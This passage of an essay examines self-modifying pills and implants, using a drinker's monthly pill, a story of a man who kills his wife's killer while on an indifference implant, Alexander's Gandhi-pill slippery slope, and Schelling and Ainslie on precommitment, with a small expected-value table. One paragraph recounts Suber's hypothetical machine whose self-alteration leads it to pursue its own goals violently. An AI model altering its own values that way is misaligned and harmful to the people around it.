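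He tells himself that this commits him to very little. The implant will remove his conviction that human life matters, but it won't make him kill anyone. He also admits that he has always liked options that save him from facing the same choice again. If he refused the implant, he would have to keep refusing it every day for the rest of his life.

Before he shoots the robber, he asks why Amy died. The robber says that things were going wrong, he lost his temper, and she was there. With the implant working, this seems a perfectly adequate explanation, and five years of grief disappear.

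The implant stops working on time, but the robber is still dead, and the man remembers how peaceful it was not to care. He had expected this insight to vanish with the implant. His old beliefs have come back, but he still wants the peace. About a month later, he returns to the shop to buy a permanent version. Part of him finds the idea repugnant, but he reflects that this feeling won't last long.

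No implant is influencing him when he makes this decision. The time limit has worked as designed, but the experience has changed what he wants.

We can't object merely because the experience changed his mind, since the drinker also hopes to learn from her month on the pill. If she sleeps better and quarrels less with her husband, she has good reason to renew, because that is why she took it. The man in the story has learned only that it is pleasant not to care, which is no evidence that his wife's death didn't matter.

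The drinker could make a milder version of his mistake. Perhaps she most enjoyed having nothing to decide at seven o'clock, and now wants a pill for each of her other difficult decisions. She should be more suspicious of that wish than of a wish for more good mornings.

She can also do things on the pill that she can't undo when it wears off. She might sell a cellar of good wine or tell an old friend that he is boring without a drink. She would be wise to put off such steps until the month is over. New habits can last too, as the naltrexone trial suggested. If she gets used to going to bed at nine and refusing invitations, her evenings after the pill won't be the same as those before it, and she may underestimate how much the pill has changed.

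### Passions that come in bunches

The pill's narrow scope is meant to protect the rest of her life. It also makes the time limit more useful, because she needs her other desires and her beliefs to judge how the month went. But a pill can leave those desires and beliefs unchanged only if they don't depend on the desire it removes.

*The two faces of akratics anonymous* (Bovens, 1999) gives a reason to doubt that desires are so separate. Its narrator, a weak-willed philosopher, has given up smoking and bars, partly by telling all his friends he was quitting and by moving to a suburb an hour from his favourite bar. These methods work, but he finds that "passions, like grapes, come in bunches", and that picking out a few spoils the look of the rest. He never felt guilty about drinking lattes or going to dinner parties, yet he is now aware of having permission whenever he does either, and he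 has stopped caring about both.

This is a comic confession, so it doesn't show how often such things happen. Its narrator may also have lost his pleasures for a reason that doesn't apply to the pill. He has to watch himself to stay away from cigarettes, and then he can't help watching himself at dinner parties too. On the standard pill, the drinker has no wish for wine to guard against, so she shouldn't become so watchful. The resolve pill carries more of this risk, since she would still want the wine and have to turn it down.

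But desires can also depend on each other without any such watchfulness. Suppose the drinker likes cooking for friends on Fridays, partly because she enjoys choosing a wine to go with the food. The pill doesn't directly affect her wish to cook, but it takes away one of her reasons for cooking. By the summer she may have stopped inviting people, though the pill did only what the doctor said it would. A real drug might also weaken several desires directly, as semaglutide does by reducing people's appetite for both food and alcohol.

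She may not notice such a loss herself, because someone who no longer looks forward to concerts doesn't usually miss them. Before the first dose, she could list what she most looks forward to in an ordinary week. At the end of the month, she could check how many of those things she did and whether she enjoyed them.

Bovens's narrator also meets people who don't prune their passions at all. They arrange their lives so that their vices are useful, as when a greedy man becomes a stockbroker or a talkative one becomes a philosopher. The drinker could likewise go into the wine trade, but this would do little to prevent her hangovers.

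A pill can also change exactly the desire it targets and still not achieve what the person wanted. The philosopher Peter Suber gave an extreme example in a 2002 essay on machines that can alter themselves. One machine tries to become less narcissistic and more considerate, but ends up pursuing its own goals at other people's expense, even through violence. Suber thought humans would face a similar danger, because we will probably have precise tools for altering our brains long before we know how to use them well.

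The drinker might take the pill to be better company. She loses her wish for wine, but her friends' drinking now irritates her, and she lectures them about it. If she asks only whether she still wants wine, she will think the pill worked.

Suber thought that if someone looks for joy and comes to think tranquillity is better, we could respect this as learning. So if the drinker hoped for livelier evenings but prefers the quieter ones she got, she needn't conclude that the pill has failed. But she should be able to say what is better about them.

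### Gandhi's next pill

Low stakes limit the harm from a single mistake, but the drinker may make the same decision many times. *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (Alexander, 2012) shows this danger with the series of million-dollar Gandhi pills described earlier. The first pill seems a good bargain because Gandhi can give the money to charity and, with 99 per cent of his original reluctance to murder, is still very unlikely to kill anyone.

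Suppose Gandhi thinks he could safely take five pills but no more. After five, his commitment to pacifism is at 95 per cent. If he is always comfortable with losing another five points, he will then be willing to go down to 90, then to 85, and will never want to stop. After a hundred pills, he has been paid a hundred million dollars and is no longer reluctant to murder.

Gandhi goes wrong because he measures each change from where he is now. If he measured from where he started, he would stop at 95 per cent. Alexander's remedy is to fix a limit in advance, which he calls a Schelling fence. Schelling pointed out that people often coordinate on an option because it stands out, and Alexander suggests that a person's earlier and later selves can do the same. Gandhi might swear an oath to take only five pills. If he doesn't trust himself to keep it, he can give his most valuable possessions to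 a friend, who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. He needs a commitment like this because at 95 per cent he will want to move the limit to 90.

The drinking pill shouldn't make the woman care less about the rest of her life with every dose, so she isn't in quite the same danger. But Alexander gives another example, without pills. He plays a computer game in the evening and means to stop at midnight. At midnight, ten more minutes of play seem worth more than ten minutes of sleep. They seem so again at 12:10, and he is still playing at sunrise. If he had thought of midnight as the only limit he was likely to keep, the choice would have been between stopping then and playing all night.

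Small losses could add up for the drinker in the same way. Suppose on the pill she goes to the pub one fewer evening each month than she used to. One evening hardly matters, and each month looks like the last. But after three years she has missed 36 evenings, and her friends may have stopped inviting her. To notice the loss, she has to compare each month with the month before her first dose.

The stakes can also rise while the pill stays the same. If she takes a job with a wine merchant, a dose that used to mean a dull evening could now lose her the job. And if each renewal seems unimportant, she may not think about the twelfth long enough to notice that her circumstances have changed.

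### What a chance to stop is worth

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the time limit depends on the person using it. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the pill is harmful to the drinker. If it is good for her, she gains 1 for every month she is on it, and if it is harmful, she loses 10. She is thinking about the next ten years, or 120 months. A permanent pill is then worth

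0.9 × 120 − 0.1 × 10 × 120 = 108 − 120 = −12,

so she should refuse it, although it would probably be good for her.

With monthly doses, she can stop. Let q be the chance that she notices the harm at the end of any harmful month and doesn't renew. She suffers the first month for certain, the second with probability 1 − q, the third with probability (1 − q)², and so on. The expected number of harmful months is therefore

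(1 − (1 − q)¹²⁰) / q.

If q is 50 per cent, any harm lasts 2 months on average. The possible harm then reduces the value of the monthly pill by 0.1 × 10 × 2 = 2, to 106. If q is 1 per cent, any harm lasts about 70 months on average, and the pill is worth about 38. If she can never recognise the harm, it lasts all 120 months, and the pill is again worth −12.

She also doesn't need to review the pill every month if she reviews it well, as the last row shows.

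| How she takes the pill | Chance of catching harm at each review | Value over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently | No review | −12 |
| Monthly doses | 50 per cent | 106 |
| Monthly doses | 1 per cent | 38 |
| Monthly doses | Zero | −12 |
| Six-monthly doses | 50 per cent | 96 |

With these numbers, even very poor judgement is better than none. The monthly pill is worth taking as long as q is above about 0.2 per cent, but only because the harm is fairly small. If a harmful pill made her worse off by 100 a month instead of 10, the monthly pill would still be worth 88 with a q of 50 per cent, but about −593 with a q of 1 per cent. So she needs better judgement when the stakes are higher.

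The calculation assumes that all the harm stops when she stops taking the pill. Suppose instead that a harmful pill does 1,200 worth of damage in the first month, for example by leading her to do something she can't undo. The value is then −12 no matter how good her judgement is, because she can't act on it in time.

It also assumes that she never gives up a good pill by mistake. If the returning wish for wine gives her a 10 per cent chance of doing so each month, she can expect only ten good months instead of 120. Even if she is still good at catching harm, the pill is worth 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7, down from 106. This exaggerates the loss, since she could start again later, but she still needs protection against giving up the pill too easily as well as against staying on it too long.

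### How she could judge better

She should first decide when she is sober, and preferably not hungover. She could also wait a week between asking for the pill and taking it. Schelling (1982) notes in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* that the law mainly guards against impetuous decisions by requiring a delay. This works when the delay outlasts the impetuous mood, so a week would not protect her from a mood that lasted all winter.

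Before the first dose, she should also write down what would count as success and failure. She might decide to renew only if she has slept well on at least twenty nights and seen her friends at least three times. Her later self can then check what happened without remembering how much each thing used to matter. The list should include things the pill might damage as well as things it should improve, and she shouldn't loosen it just because last month's result fell slightly short.

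Somebody else should help her check. Her husband can count the quarrels as well as she can, and he may notice that she has stopped singing in the kitchen. But he prefers her sober, so he isn't impartial. Schelling admits to a similar bias, since he has given up smoking and now prefers people near him not to smoke. He also suggests that a person's rival selves could each hire an attorney to negotiate. The drinker could do this informally by asking her husband to speak for her morning self and a friend from the pub to speak for her evening self.

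She should then spend time off the pill before deciding whether to renew. The break has to be long enough for the drug to leave her body and for her to have a few ordinary evenings. With semaglutide, a weekend wouldn't be enough, because about 3 per cent of the drug would remain even after five weeks.

She loses the benefits of a good pill during each break. Suppose she alternates six months on the pill with one month off, and has a 50 per cent chance of catching any harm at each break. In the ten-year example, she would be on a good pill for 103 months instead of 120, and the arrangement would be worth about 81. That is less than she would get from equally reliable monthly reviews, but more than twice the 38 she would get from monthly reviews that caught harm 1 per cent of the time.

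A month's break could be dangerous for a woman whose liver is failing, so she may have to keep taking the pill and rely more on blood tests and other people's observations.

Finally, she needs a way to stop, as Ammann's criterion also requires. If the effect ends unless she renews it, forgetting an appointment returns her to her old condition. This is a sensible default for someone who drinks two glasses a night, but the woman with the failing liver might reasonably prefer to receive each dose unless she cancels it. Both should also know what to do if the pill makes them miserable on the third day, since a one-month limit would still leave 27 days to go.

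### The price of tying one's hands

If the drinker expects to cancel a good pill at seven in the evening, she could ask her husband to promise not to let her. But what should he do if at seven she says she has changed her mind and releases him from the promise?

Schelling discusses this problem through a scene in an old film of *Moby-Dick*. A whale has bitten off Captain Ahab's leg, and three sailors hold him down while the ship's blacksmith burns the stump with a hot iron to save his life. Ahab understands what they are doing and begs them not to. Schelling first thought the sailors were obviously right, because in Ahab's place he would have thanked them afterwards. But then he wondered what his thanks would prove. He was judging while in no pain, and he couldn't find a way to compare an hour of agony with the rest of a life. He concluded that he was simply taking the side of the Ahab who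 wanted to live.

Schelling thinks that in familiar cases we usually owe more to the earlier self who asked for our help, because that is the person we will have to face in the morning. So the husband should probably keep his promise if his wife has obviously just smelled a neighbour's wine. But we wouldn't help someone with anorexia keep a resolution to starve herself, and Schelling thinks some attempts to quit smoking are so unlikely to succeed that it is better to stop trying. If the drinker says at seven o'clock that the pill has made her miserable for a week, her husband should listen, even though she told him not to.

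He couldn't legally force her to continue in any case. Schelling explains that in America someone can check into a weight-loss camp and ask the staff not to let her leave, but they have to let her go if she changes her mind. She can arrange to pay them only if they succeed in keeping her. The courts don't enforce promises people make to themselves, which Schelling calls vows, following the legal scholar Charles Fried. He thinks it's worth considering how the law might help people keep their vows, but he doesn't assume this would be good for them, since they might bind themselves to things they later regret.

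The same commitment that stops the drinker from giving up a good pill may also stop her from giving up a harmful one. In the ten-year example, suppose that without a commitment, she has a 10 per cent chance each month of giving up a good pill and a 50 per cent chance of giving up a harmful one. The pill is then worth 7. If her husband's promise reduces these chances to 1 and 10 per cent respectively, it is worth about 53. But if he never lets her stop, it is worth −12, like the permanent pill. A commitment that makes the pill harder to give up can therefore be very useful to her, as long as she can still give it up.

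Ainslie (1999), in *The Dangers of Willpower*, warns that personal rules can do harm. A rule works partly by making each choice a test of whether a person will keep it in future. That gives her a strong reason to resist temptation, but it also makes a single lapse seem like proof that she has no self-control. Ainslie notes that alcoholics so often lost their sobriety after one drink that people used to blame a physical reflex. Someone who is only trying to cut down can have a bad evening without abandoning the effort. Rules also tempt people to distort the facts, so the drinker might avoid counting her evenings with friends if she suspected the number was too low.

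Ainslie also points out that some rules are easier to keep because they are clearer. A heroin user who is giving up can tell exactly when he has broken his rule, but someone trying not to overeat has to keep judging how much is too much. "No new dose without a month off" is a clearer rule than "no more doses than are good for me". If the drinker skips a break, she should take the next one when it is due rather than decide that the rule has failed.
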